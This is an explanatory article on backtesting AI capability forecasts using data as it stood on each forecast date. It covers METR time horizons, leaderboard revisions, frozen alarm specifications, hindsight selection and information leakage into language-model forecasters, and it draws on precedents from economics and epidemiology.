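# Backtesting AI forecasts on the data available at each forecast date

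## What it means to test a forecast on the data of its day

Backtesting means running a forecasting method on past dates with known outcomes to find out how well it would have done. Economists do it with models of inflation, epidemiologists with models of case counts, and people who forecast AI progress with trends in test results. A backtest is fair only if the method uses nothing that became public after the forecast date. This condition is hard to meet for AI because much of the record on early models dates from years after their release.

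METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of software task, in human working time, at which a model has a one-half chance of success. Suppose someone today collects METR's figures for every model released before 2025, fits a straight line through their logarithms, and checks whether the line predicts the models of 2025. Nobody could have made that forecast on 1 January 2025, because METR did not introduce the measure until that March. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it and scored models going back to GPT-2, from 2019. Scoring the oldest models required METR to write 66 new tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so METR tested the closest available substitutes and plotted the results at the originals'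 release dates. METR then enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and corrected its fitting method that March, so today's figures for the models of 2024 did not exist in 2025 either.

### Terms

A *backtest* is a test of a forecasting method on past dates whose outcomes the tester already knows. The *forecast date*, also called the origin, is the past date on which the method must issue its forecast. The *forecast distance* is the time from then to the date being forecast. Economists usually call this distance the horizon, but in AI forecasting that word now usually refers to METR's measure. An *indicator* is a quantity with a stated rule for when it signals that a capability change is coming. For example, the quantity could be the best score on a particular test, and the rule could be that a rise of ten points in six months signals a change.

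*As-of data* are the data exactly as published on the forecast date, before later additions and corrections. Economists call such a snapshot a vintage. *Final data* are the latest available version, including all additions and corrections made since. Final data can still go out of date. October's did when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest results on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new results included tasks far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

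A *pseudo-out-of-sample* test fits the method only to observations dated before the forecast date, but takes them from today's version of the data. A real-time study instead uses the version available at the time. In an example from macroforecast's *Real-Time Vintages*, a software guide for economic forecasters, a model fitted in March 2010 uses the March 2010 snapshot, without later revisions.

The as-of rule applies to the data a method uses to make a forecast. The data used to score the forecast is a separate choice, and final data may be the right choice for that purpose. macroforecast lets users score against either the latest figure or the first one released, and requires them to choose before the run.

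### The measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a *benchmark score* is usually the percentage that a model gets right. The score depends on the model and its elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that the testers give it. Better elicitation can raise an old model's score years after its release.

A *leaderboard* is a public table that ranks models by score. Its maintainers add new results and sometimes rescore or remove old ones, so the live page shows only the current rankings. Anyone who wants earlier rankings has to rebuild them from archived copies.

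*Chatbot Arena* is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It converts the votes into ratings on the Elo scale from chess, where only the differences between ratings matter. A model with rating A should beat a model with rating B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. Because the site estimates all ratings together, votes on new models can change an old model's rating.

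METR's *time horizon*, the measure from the opening example, is the task length h at which a model's estimated chance of success is one half. A task's length t is the geometric mean of the times skilled professionals took when they completed it successfully. The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)) to its successes and failures. In this formula, p is the chance of success, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, σ's input is zero and p is one half. METR (2026) explained in a post on its modelling assumptions that it fits the curve separately for each model. A new model's results therefore can't change an old model's horizon, though they can change its Elo rating. An old model's horizon can still change if METR uses a new set of tasks or a new formula.

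The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, puts models on a single scale even when they have not all been run on the same benchmarks. It uses all the scores together to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Any new batch of scores can therefore change the values for models that are years old.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasters mostly use it to predict the other measures. For a standard language model, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. Developers often disclose neither number, so many entries in the record are outsiders' estimates, which can change.

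### Three dates for every score

Each observation in these series has three dates: when the model was released, when its score was first published, and when that score was last revised. These dates are unusually easy to find for time horizons because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a log of additions and corrections. The table shows four cases, with revisions logged as of May 2026.

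| Model | Release | Horizon first published | Last revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | March 2025 | 3 March 2026 |
| o1 | December 2024 | March 2025 | 3 March 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 3 March 2026 |

The dates are written r, p and v, and the forecast date is T. A pseudo-out-of-sample test uses today's value of every observation with r ≤ T, regardless of p and v. A test on as-of data uses only observations with p ≤ T, each with the value it had at T. For a model already out at T, the two tests use the same number only if v ≤ T.

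With T at 1 January 2024, the pseudo-out-of-sample test can use five models from METR's series: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4. The as-of test can use none of them. With T at 1 January 2026, the difference is smaller. The as-of test excludes Gemini 3 Pro, because METR had not yet published its horizon, and uses the values the remaining models had before the larger task set and the March correction. A series like METR's, whose early values were measured years after the dates they are plotted at, is a *back-filled series*.

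### Five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

An in-sample fit is the weakest support for a forecasting method. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The line describes the past well, but it was fitted to every point, so the fit is little evidence of how well the line would predict new ones. An in-sample fit is more useful for ruling out curves that cannot describe the record, which are hardly worth backtesting. METR reports that an exponential curve fits the models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

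A pseudo-out-of-sample test on final data fits a curve to the earlier observations and checks it against the later ones. It detects overfitting, where a curve follows every early point closely but misses the later ones. Kwa and colleagues ran a similar test in reverse. They fitted the trend to models from 2023 to 2025, excluding the very short tasks, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. Tests of this kind cannot show what anyone could have forecast at the time, because the inputs already contain later knowledge.

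When data can only be partly reconstructed, testers restore what they can from archives and substitute other data for the rest. With METR's log, for example, a tester can drop every horizon that was still unpublished on the forecast date, even where the old values are lost. This measures the effect of late publication but not the effect of revisions. The choice of substitute matters. *Macroeconomic nowcasting (st)ability*, a 2025 article on estimating the current state of an economy, compared models trained on different versions of the same series. Judged against early releases, the models reached a rank correlation of 0.951 when trained on real-time data, 0.952 on provisional first values, and 0.905 on current data. The last figure has a wide spread (about 0.10 either way), so the gap is suggestive at best. Still, first-published AI scores often survive in launch announcements, and they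 look like a better substitute than today's corrected scores.

Full as-of data give the method every figure as it stood on each forecast date. The test then measures how the method would have done if someone had run it on those dates, which is the purpose of a backtest. Knowledge of what happened later can still leak in through the method's designer. Stark and Croushore (2001), in *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, concede that people who build a model today know how history went, and that not much can be done about it.

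A forecast published in advance closes that leak too. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR based part of its risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an aggressive extrapolation of time horizons over the following six months. Such forecasts are the best evidence, but they are also the scarcest. They can't be scored until the period they cover has passed, and a single correct forecast may be luck. The measurements can also become unreliable before then. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The paper by Kwa and colleagues dates from March 2025, but its current text covers o3, which METR added in April, so whoever scores the forecast should use a dated copy.

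### What archived data revealed in economics

Stark and Croushore worked with 136 quarterly snapshots of US economic statistics, from November 1965 to August 1999. Revisions changed some figures a lot. The estimate of output growth for early 1977 was 5.2 percent at first, 9.6 percent by February 1981, and 5.0 percent in May 2000. Such revisions also affect forecasts. When Stark and Croushore forecast growth for the last quarter of 1975 using data for the same historical period from successive snapshots, their forecasts ranged from 4.89 to 10.68 percent.

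Revisions change a forecast more when the series depends strongly on its own past values. If a model predicts the next value as μ + φ₁ × (last value) + φ₂ × (value before that), and revisions change those two values by d₁ and d₂, the forecast changes by φ₁d₁ + φ₂d₂. Revisions therefore have little effect when the coefficients are near zero, but when φ₁ is near one, a revision to the last value changes the forecast by almost the same amount. Inflation is more persistent than output growth, and its forecasts proved more sensitive to revision. A steadily climbing capability trend is even more persistent, so a forecast extrapolated from the latest score changes by the full amount of any revision to that score.

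Stark and Croushore compared forecasts made from real-time data and from final data, using an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own recent values. The typical error for output growth was nearly the same, at 3.61 percentage points on real-time data and 3.63 on final data. For inflation, the error was 1.73 on real-time data and 1.35 on final data, so testing on final data understated the model's error by about a fifth.

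The tie for output also arose partly because differences between shorter periods cancelled out. Over 1970–74 final data gave the larger error, 4.86 against 4.39 for real-time data, but over the next five years real-time data gave the larger error. Stark and Croushore describe an imaginary analyst, Frank, who reads of a model with an error of 4.85 for 1975–79 and gets 4.36 with his own. He later discovers that the published result came from the same model run on real-time data. AI backtests have to rely on similarly short periods. Kwa and colleagues, for example, base their main trend on 12 frontier models over six years.

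The index of leading indicators, an older case in their literature survey, is closer to a warning indicator. It combines statistics that are supposed to turn before the economy does. Diebold and Rudebusch found in 1991 that using real-time data made a crucial difference to the index's forecasting record, because its compilers had picked the components after the fact. Later work found that the index did not improve real-time forecasts of industrial production, though it may have improved those of total output.

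Data revisions can affect some forecasting methods more than others, and so change which one ranks best. Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, ranked twelve models of inflation, interest rates and unemployment, once on as-of data and once pseudo-out-of-sample. He compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when they match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the United States, τ was mostly close to 1, especially after 2010. For the euro area at one month ahead, it was around zero during and between the recessions, and at times negative. One small model came first in the pseudo-out-of-sample ranking and second to last on as-of data. At one year ahead, the euro-area rankings mostly agreed again.

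Pfarrhofer attributes the contrast to the release schedule. Euro-area statistics come out late and irregularly, so on any date the data for the most recent months are incomplete. AI scores come out in much the same way, which makes the euro area the more worrying precedent.

### Revisions within weeks: epidemic data

The documentation for the Epidata API, a public service for epidemic data, gives successive estimates of the share of outpatient doctor visits in Pennsylvania on 1 May 2020 that were related to COVID. The estimate rose from 2.58% as of 7 May to 3.66% by 15 May and 5.97% by 4 July, as records of more visits came in. If a backtest of a forecast dated 7 May uses the July figure, the forecaster gets a value more than twice the one available that day.

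The mistake is easy to make in code. CMU Delphi's *Sliding version-unaware and version-aware ARX forecasters across dates*, a worked example from a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, makes it on purpose by setting each figure's publication date to the day the figure describes. Anyone who filters AI scores by model release date makes the same mistake. The example then repeats the COVID forecasts for US states on properly dated versions, but it reports no error totals, so it shows the technique but doesn't show the size of the effect. Its Canadian data are encouraging for AI work because no versioned source existed and the group built one from the saved change history of a GitHub repository.

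### When final data do no harm

Using real-time data does not always change a result. In *Bootstrapping out-of-sample predictability tests with real-time data*, Gonçalves, McCracken and Yao (2024) re-examined a 2007 finding that surveys forecast consumer price inflation better than models do. The original study had not used real-time data, but when they did so over the same years, they got closely matching results. Over a longer and more recent sample, the finding held for consumer prices but not for a second inflation measure, which they attribute to the two measures having moved closely together recently. They also argue on theoretical grounds that when revisions remove noise from the first figures, forecast errors become correlated with the inputs, and standard significance tests can mislead.

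If a revision multiplies every AI time horizon by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same, because the line through the logarithms moves up or down without changing slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 207 days, that would move the date on which the trend crosses any threshold by about eight months. So a backtest on final data may be valid for the growth rate even when it would not be for a crossing date.

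Some revisions affect models unevenly. METR's March 2026 correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less, which flattens the slope a little. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A scale that took this into account would change the shape of the trend as well as its height. For a forecast date in 2024, today's values can't approximate the data available then, because METR had not yet published any time horizons.

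## Fixing the indicator before looking at the test episodes

Even perfect as-of data would not make a backtest fair if the analyst chose the indicator after seeing which ones had worked. Suppose an analyst tests 20 indicators, such as the number of models released per quarter or the price of computing time. None has any real connection with capability jumps, but each has an independent 10% chance of passing the backtest by luck. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so an analyst who reports only an indicator that passed has about an 88% chance of having one to report.

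This is hindsight selection, a form of multiple testing. A stricter pass mark can correct for it. If each indicator has only a 0.5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so falls to about 10%. A held-out episode also works if the analyst tests only one indicator on it. That indicator has a 10% chance of passing by luck, however many others the analyst discarded earlier. If the analyst tries all 20 on the held-out episode, the chance that at least one passes by luck is again 88%. Requiring each indicator to pass on three independent episodes would cut that chance to 2%, but the history of AI may not contain three.

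Real indicators overlap, so the true figure is usually below 88% and hard to get from a formula. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) dealt with the same problem by simulation. Gracia built a program that picks 20 biomedical topics a year. A pick succeeds if, three years later, the topic has at least 100 papers a year and at least three times as many as in the year before the pick. For 2017 to 2022, the program had 85 successes in 120 picks, compared with an average of 26.7 for random picks from the same candidates. Because he had tried many methods, Gracia kept all their rankings fixed, shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times, and recorded the best method's score each time. The highest score was 47, so a lucky choice among methods can't explain the 85 successes.

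The shuffling does not rule out every kind of hindsight, because Gracia developed the program knowing the outcomes. He measured part of the effect of this knowledge on an earlier version of the test. The best combination of methods had 88 successes when he chose it after seeing the scores, and 82 when he ran the same procedure blind.

### What to write down

The remedy is a frozen specification, a dated document that sets out the whole test before anyone runs it. The invented example in the table uses the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to warn of unusually fast growth in METR's time horizon.

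| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Data source and version | Inputs: the last archived copy of the leaderboard before each forecast date. Outcomes: METR's time horizons as they stood on 1 December 2026 |
| Formula | Rise in the best score over the previous six months |
| Alarm threshold | 10 percentage points or more |
| Event definition | The longest time horizon of any model grows at least sixfold in 12 months (the long-run trend gives about 3.4-fold) |
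| Forecast distance | The 12 months start no more than six months after the alarm |
| Scoring rule | Share of events with an alarm beforehand, and share of alarms with no event afterwards |
| Exclusions | Scores that only the model's developer has reported |
| Failure | Alarms before fewer than two of three held-out events, or more false alarms than true ones |

Updating the data can change the results even when the program stays the same. Gracia used a copy of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, which he froze in August 2026. When he reran the unchanged program on that copy plus seven weeks of updates, it picked the same 20 topics for 2025, but eight of them changed rank.

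The scoring rule should also specify which set of cases is used to calculate the success rate expected by chance. Only 1.4% of all the topics that Gracia tracked grew fast enough to count as successes, so 120 random picks from the whole set would include about two successes. Among the candidates his program considers, the rate is 22.3%. The program looks 47 times better than chance when compared with the whole set, but about three times better when compared with its own candidates. Tests of AI indicators also need a stated chance rate, because if capability jumps followed half of all quarters since 2023, an alarm that sounds at random would be right half the time.

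Gracia has written down what he will conclude from his current lists, including if they fail, when he scores them in 2029 and 2030. If they succeed as often as the historical picks did, he will conclude that the historical test was not too optimistic. If they beat chance by less than the historical picks did, he will conclude that the test was too optimistic. If they do not beat chance at all, he will publish the historical result as an artefact of hindsight.

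A timestamp stops the analyst from rewriting the document later. Gracia computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and records it in the Bitcoin blockchain. For most backtests, a public repository with dated versions would probably be enough. Neither method proves that the analyst wrote only one specification. Someone could timestamp ten and later reveal only the one that worked, so the record has to include the abandoned ones. Gracia leaves withdrawn lists on record and declares each withdrawal. He keeps the program's specification secret, though, so outsiders will be able to check his picks but not rerun his method.

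### A threshold of two and a ratio of 1.95

The alarm threshold is perhaps the easiest item in a specification to adjust afterwards without anyone noticing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, describes a detector for sudden accelerations in AI progress. The detector takes the models that set a new capability record at release, plots their capability over time, and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint chosen by the fitting procedure. It reports an acceleration if the slope after the breakpoint is more than twice the slope before it.

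On the historical data, the procedure put the breakpoint in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95, so the detector reported no acceleration. With a threshold of 1.9, it would have reported an acceleration, so anyone who set the threshold after seeing the ratio could have chosen either result. The margin is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the slope. A later slope 2% steeper would have crossed the threshold, but the 95% interval that Ho and colleagues give for the overall slope is 0.45 to 0.67, or about 20% either way.

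The choice of data also matters. The main analysis leaves out results from before 2023, which are sparse. When Ho and colleagues included them, the ratio fell to about 1.7. With a threshold of 1.9, only the shorter series would show an acceleration, while with a threshold of 1.5, both would. On METR's measure, the doubling time of the horizon may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75. Ho and colleagues report all of these numbers and acknowledge that choosing a starting year adds a risk of overfitting. An analyst who reported only one combination of data and threshold could present the same history as a clear acceleration or as none.

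A sensible threshold depends on how often the detector is wrong. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Lowering the threshold would make false alarms more common, but if it stays at two and the estimates scatter evenly around the truth, the detector will miss a real doubling about half the time. The analyst can use simulated data to count both false alarms and missed accelerations, and choose a threshold before looking at the real record.

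This was also a single run on data that extended well into 2025, so it does not show when an alarm would have sounded. Finding out would require repeating the calculation at many forecast dates, and the index's old values change whenever Epoch re-estimates it. The specification should also fix the forecast dates. Ho and colleagues deliberately started a trial trend forecast in September 2024, just before reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared.

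### Blind tests on new training runs

The most thorough example of a frozen alarm rule comes from *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), which used models small enough to train on one consumer graphics card. The paper studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed the earlier occurrence. Induction appears abruptly in training, while the model's overall error falls smoothly. Howe's indicator was a simpler internal component that attends to the previous token and forms before induction appears.

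Howe trained 30 models with identical settings and different random starting points. The rule raised an alarm when the component's score reached 0.10, and the ability appeared a median of 975 training steps later, about 15% of the run. Howe then froze the rule, which would raise an alarm at 0.10 and forecast that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps later.

Two blind tests followed, each on ten new runs with settings the rule had not been tried on. In one, Howe widened the model and made repetition rarer in the training data. The ability appeared within the forecast interval in all ten runs; the pass mark was seven. In the other, Howe replaced the artificial language that the models learned, and the ability appeared within the interval in nine of the ten runs, matching the intended 90% rate. Each test also included three runs in which the ability could not develop, and the rule did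 not trigger in any of them.

These are good results from small samples. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, and a rule that raises a false alarm in half of such runs would still have a one-in-eight chance of raising none in three. Howe therefore built a harder case, a language in which the early component is useful for its own sake. There the rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs where induction could not develop. Requiring early signs of the copying behaviour at the same time removed every false alarm.

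The fixed interval failed in another experiment, where halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long. Howe replaced it with a proportional interval, which predicts that the ability will appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the number of steps at which the alarm sounded. Howe then froze the new rule and tested it on five runs at a new learning rate, and it was right in all five. After a rule is revised, its earlier successes no longer count as blind tests.

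The event definition also failed. Howe had frozen it as the point at which a run reaches half its maximum score, but in one public family of models a single outlier late in training distorted that maximum. Suppose a score levels off at 10, so that the halfway mark is 5. One stray reading of 24 moves the mark to 12, which the plateau never reaches, so the event is dated to the stray reading. Howe switched to a fixed level that the score must reach at two consecutive checks. A halfway mark also breaks the as-of rule, because nobody knows the maximum until the run is over. The equivalent in AI history would be to date a breakthrough by when models got halfway to today's best score.

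Howe published a list of 11 failures. In one, the scoring rule compared only how well each method ranked the runs from earliest to latest. A method based on the model's overall error tied with the indicator, with a rank correlation of 0.977, but its median warning was just 50 steps, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. In another, an indicator from an earlier part of the project seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but tests on fresh runs showed that it was mostly detecting Howe's own changes to the training. Without the list, readers could not tell how many attempts lay behind the successes.

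The study covers one ability with a known precursor, and Howe registered the predictions in a public repository of Howe's own, without a third party. Its main advantage over historical work is that Howe could order new runs whose results nobody knew. False alarms are hard to count in historical work because developers train each frontier model once, with no matching run in which a particular ability cannot develop. There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. Howe examined five public sets of models that shared the same key settings, and induction appeared in all five after about 2.1 billion tokens, so they count as one observation in a test of timing. The same may be true of a dozen models from different companies that all improved in the months after one advance.

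### A boom kept out of view

Economists who study financial crises can't order new history either, but they can set the latest episode aside. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, compared 89 indicators of costly booms in 18 countries. An indicator signals in any quarter in which it exceeds a chosen percentile of its own past values. To choose the percentile, they tried every fifth one from the 5th to the 95th and kept the one with the smallest loss:

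L = θ × (share of missed quarters) + (1 − θ) × (share of false alarms)

A missed quarter is one with no signal even though a costly boom began within the next six quarters. A false alarm is a signal that no such boom followed, and false alarms are counted as a share of all quarters not followed by such a boom. The weight θ measures how much the user minds missing a boom compared with getting a false alarm.

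Alessi and Detken made these choices using 24 costly booms between 1979 and 2002. One of the best indicators was the global private credit gap, which measures how far lending relative to GDP exceeds its trend. With equal weights, it signalled in 82% of the quarters before a costly boom and in 32% of other quarters. They then applied the indicators to the boom of the mid-2000s. They had not used this boom for tuning because they needed three years of later GDP figures to classify a boom as costly and did not have them yet.

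Alessi and Detken re-estimated the credit gap's trend every quarter, and the number of signals from early 2005 to the third quarter of 2007 depended on how they set the threshold. The gap signalled in seven of the 11 quarters when the threshold was the 70th percentile of past gaps recalculated from the latest trend, but in none when it was the 90th percentile of past gaps as first calculated.

Performance in the earlier booms did not clearly show which version to trust. Alessi and Detken measure usefulness by how far an indicator reduces the loss compared with ignoring it. With θ at 0.4, the version that gave seven signals in the 2005–2007 boom scored 0.14, and the version that gave none scored 0.13. With θ at 0.3, the weighting used for those signal counts, the version that gave none had the better record. An analyst who had chosen it on that basis would have missed the boom that ended in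 the financial crisis. A specification that named only "the global credit gap" would have fit either version, so it would not have determined whether the indicator signaled the boom.

Alessi and Detken used the latest version of the statistics, lagged to approximate publication delays, so the test was not fully on as-of data. They also chose the percentiles knowing about all the booms up to 2002. The journal version, Alessi and Detken (2011), has a more modest title, *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*.

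### What the analyst already knows

A specification dated December 2026 can prove that the analyst fixed the rule before running a backtest on 2024, but the analyst still remembers 2024. Anyone who designs an indicator of acceleration today knows that reasoning models arrived late that year, and will tend to think of quantities that rose beforehand. A frozen specification still helps, because it keeps the analyst from adjusting the rule again after seeing the results.

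*Backtesting with LLMs*, a post by FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting systems, compares the problem to judging human traders. Traders who already know the result of the Brexit vote can't say what they would have done in 2016 without that knowledge, so nobody backtests them, and they have to be judged on their later returns. Similarly, Gracia reports his historical results separately from the sealed lists and bases any claim about future performance only on the lists.

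### Language models that have read the outcome

The problem is harder to see when the forecaster is a language model, because nobody can list everything the model was trained on. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways information about the outcome can reach the model or its search tools.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a model can detect that it is being backtested in 2025, it can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed before her 100th birthday in 2026. Likewise, if a backtest run in 2026 includes only settled questions, and one asks whether any AI model will reach a certain score by 2030, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that such reasoning could answer at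 least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which the tester could already have confirmed any possible answer.

Questions written after the fact from news reports have a related weakness, because the news mostly covers things that happened. In one such dataset, even weak classifiers reached more than 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions by using such shortcuts.

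Search results leak later information more directly. Web pages change while keeping their original dates. Paleka and colleagues limited one search to dates before October 2024 and got a page, supposedly from January, that highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Unchanged pages can leak information too, because today's search engines rank them using later knowledge. A search for Wuhan limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching only sources with reliable dates and ranking pages with older or simpler software.

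In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how much later information gets past date filters. They saved results from four search services for 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were still open. After the outcomes were known, they reran the searches with date filters on. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results came close to stating the outcome.

With search turned off, a model can still draw on its own memory. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date after which a model supposedly has no knowledge, but they do not guarantee it. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. The press had reported in October that a meeting was planned, and the model may have guessed the day, so its answer does not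 prove a leak. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

A model may also have read what human forecasters thought. Since May 2023, people on the prediction site Manifold had been betting on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. Copying forecasts that were public on the forecast date does not break the as-of rule, but it makes any claim that the model matches human forecasters circular. Paleka and colleagues propose showing the model the human forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it.

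FutureSearch collects 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question while the outcome is still unknown, and its forecasting system can later search only those pages, not the live web. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (FutureSearch, 2026) describes a set of 1,907 settled questions, each with its own stored pages and cutoff dates that the server enforces. One pass through the set takes hours and costs about $2,000. According to the company, systems rank in much the same order on these questions as on live ones.

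That is useful evidence for comparing systems, though it comes from a company testing its own product, and the post gives no figure for the agreement. It is weaker evidence of absolute accuracy, because a leak that helped every system equally would leave their order unchanged. Such a leak is possible because, as Tao and colleagues point out, the stored pages still pass through a live Google search, whose ranking may reflect later events. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) raises a different objection, that frozen pages usually keep a system from using the web as freely as it would in practice.

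FutureSearch acknowledges that a team can overfit a set of questions it keeps working on, so it treats live tournaments as the real test. At the time of the post, its system ranked first among 163 bots in a summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. That ranking is stronger evidence for the development method than any score on the frozen questions would be.

### Partial cures

An analyst can set aside a whole domain for testing, for example by designing an indicator on mathematics and coding results and testing it on biology. This can be a demanding test: in Howe's earlier experiments, thresholds fitted to models that learned arithmetic failed on models that learned to recognise handwritten digits, and vice versa. But AI domains tend to advance together, so an analyst who knows when coding scores jumped already has a fair idea of when other scores did. The single capability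 number that Ho and colleagues give each model explains on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

Holding out a developer probably hides even less about timing. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 0.55 units a year. Asset booms came in international waves that peaked in 1989, 2000 and 2007, so an analyst who left out one country would likewise have learned little. Holding out developers or domains is a better test of whether a formula works on other data than of whether it could have predicted a date.

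Two analysts can divide the work so that one designs the indicator while the other defines the events and chooses the held-out episodes. Neither can then tailor their part to the other's. The second analyst can also keep the outcome data and run the frozen program once, which would give a study like Howe's the outside check it lacks. Both analysts still remember the same history, but the arrangement takes little extra work and prevents deliberate and accidental tuning, which may be a larger problem in practice than that shared memory.

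Language models with early training cutoffs come closer to forecasting without access to the outcomes. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) used questions whose outcomes all became known after the latest cutoff among its models. The earliest outcome came only 19 days after that cutoff, much less than the few months that Paleka and colleagues advise, but one of the two question sets began in May, 78 days after it. The method covers little history because, as FutureSearch notes, good models usually have cutoffs within the past year, and going back further means using a weaker forecaster. FutureSearch also mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Owain Evans to train a model only on data up to 2019. Such a model could be tested on the whole period since GPT-3 without having trained on the outcomes, but its score might be a poor guide to the stronger models people would actually use.

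Publishing a forecast and waiting for new events works for models as well as for people. The closest precedent Gracia found is a study by Khanbayov and Kurban. They fixed four criteria for emerging research topics using data from 2017 to 2021, then tested them on data from 2023 to 2025. Of the topics they flagged, 27% emerged, against a base rate of 13.5%. Capability jumps are much rarer than new research topics, so an AI indicator might need many years to build a comparable record.

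Someone also has to go back and score the forecasts. Gracia describes a 2020 study that named ten research areas likely to grow exceptionally fast, with a promise to score them once the 2021 data were available. He could not find the scores. A specification should name the scoring date and the person responsible.

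## Rebuilding a leaderboard as it stood on a past date

The example specification takes its inputs from the last archived copy of a leaderboard before each forecast date. Nobody keeps such copies ready for use, so the tester has to collect saved pages, turn them into a table of dated values, and query that table as of each forecast date.

### Choosing a leaderboard with a recoverable past

Some leaderboards are easy to rebuild because of their rules. The Open LLM Leaderboard scored submitted models on six benchmarks. Each result became public once the team had run the tests, and nobody could change it afterwards. The rule was meant to discourage developers from publishing only their good scores, but it also lets a backtester who knows when each result appeared recover an earlier leaderboard by deleting all later results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*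 (2026) reports that the second version had results for 4,576 models when it stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, so the record ends that month. The creators closed the leaderboard because its benchmarks did not assess the reasoning and agentic abilities in which models were improving.

Some leaderboards have been taken offline, including those of Papers with Code, a site that linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked their results. It had some 1,500 leaderboards, according to one of its creators, cited by Coursera. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports that Meta, the site's owner, shut it down without notice on 24–25 July 2025. The address now leads to a Hugging Face page of trending papers. Codesota's *The Papers with Code API, and what replaced it* (2026) adds that the API, which programs used to fetch benchmark results, stopped responding the same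 month. Codesota presents itself as the site's successor, so it has an interest in stressing the loss. Coursera reports that the data remain publicly available, and both accounts can be right because a dataset can stay downloadable after the site that displayed it closes. But a final dataset gives only the final state, so a tester who wants the leaderboards of January 2023 needs an older release or archived pages.

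A result may have been public in a paper for months before anyone entered it on the Papers with Code leaderboard. If the specification allows any public result, the tester uses the paper's date to decide whether to include it. If it allows only results the leaderboard displayed, the tester needs a dated copy of the leaderboard.

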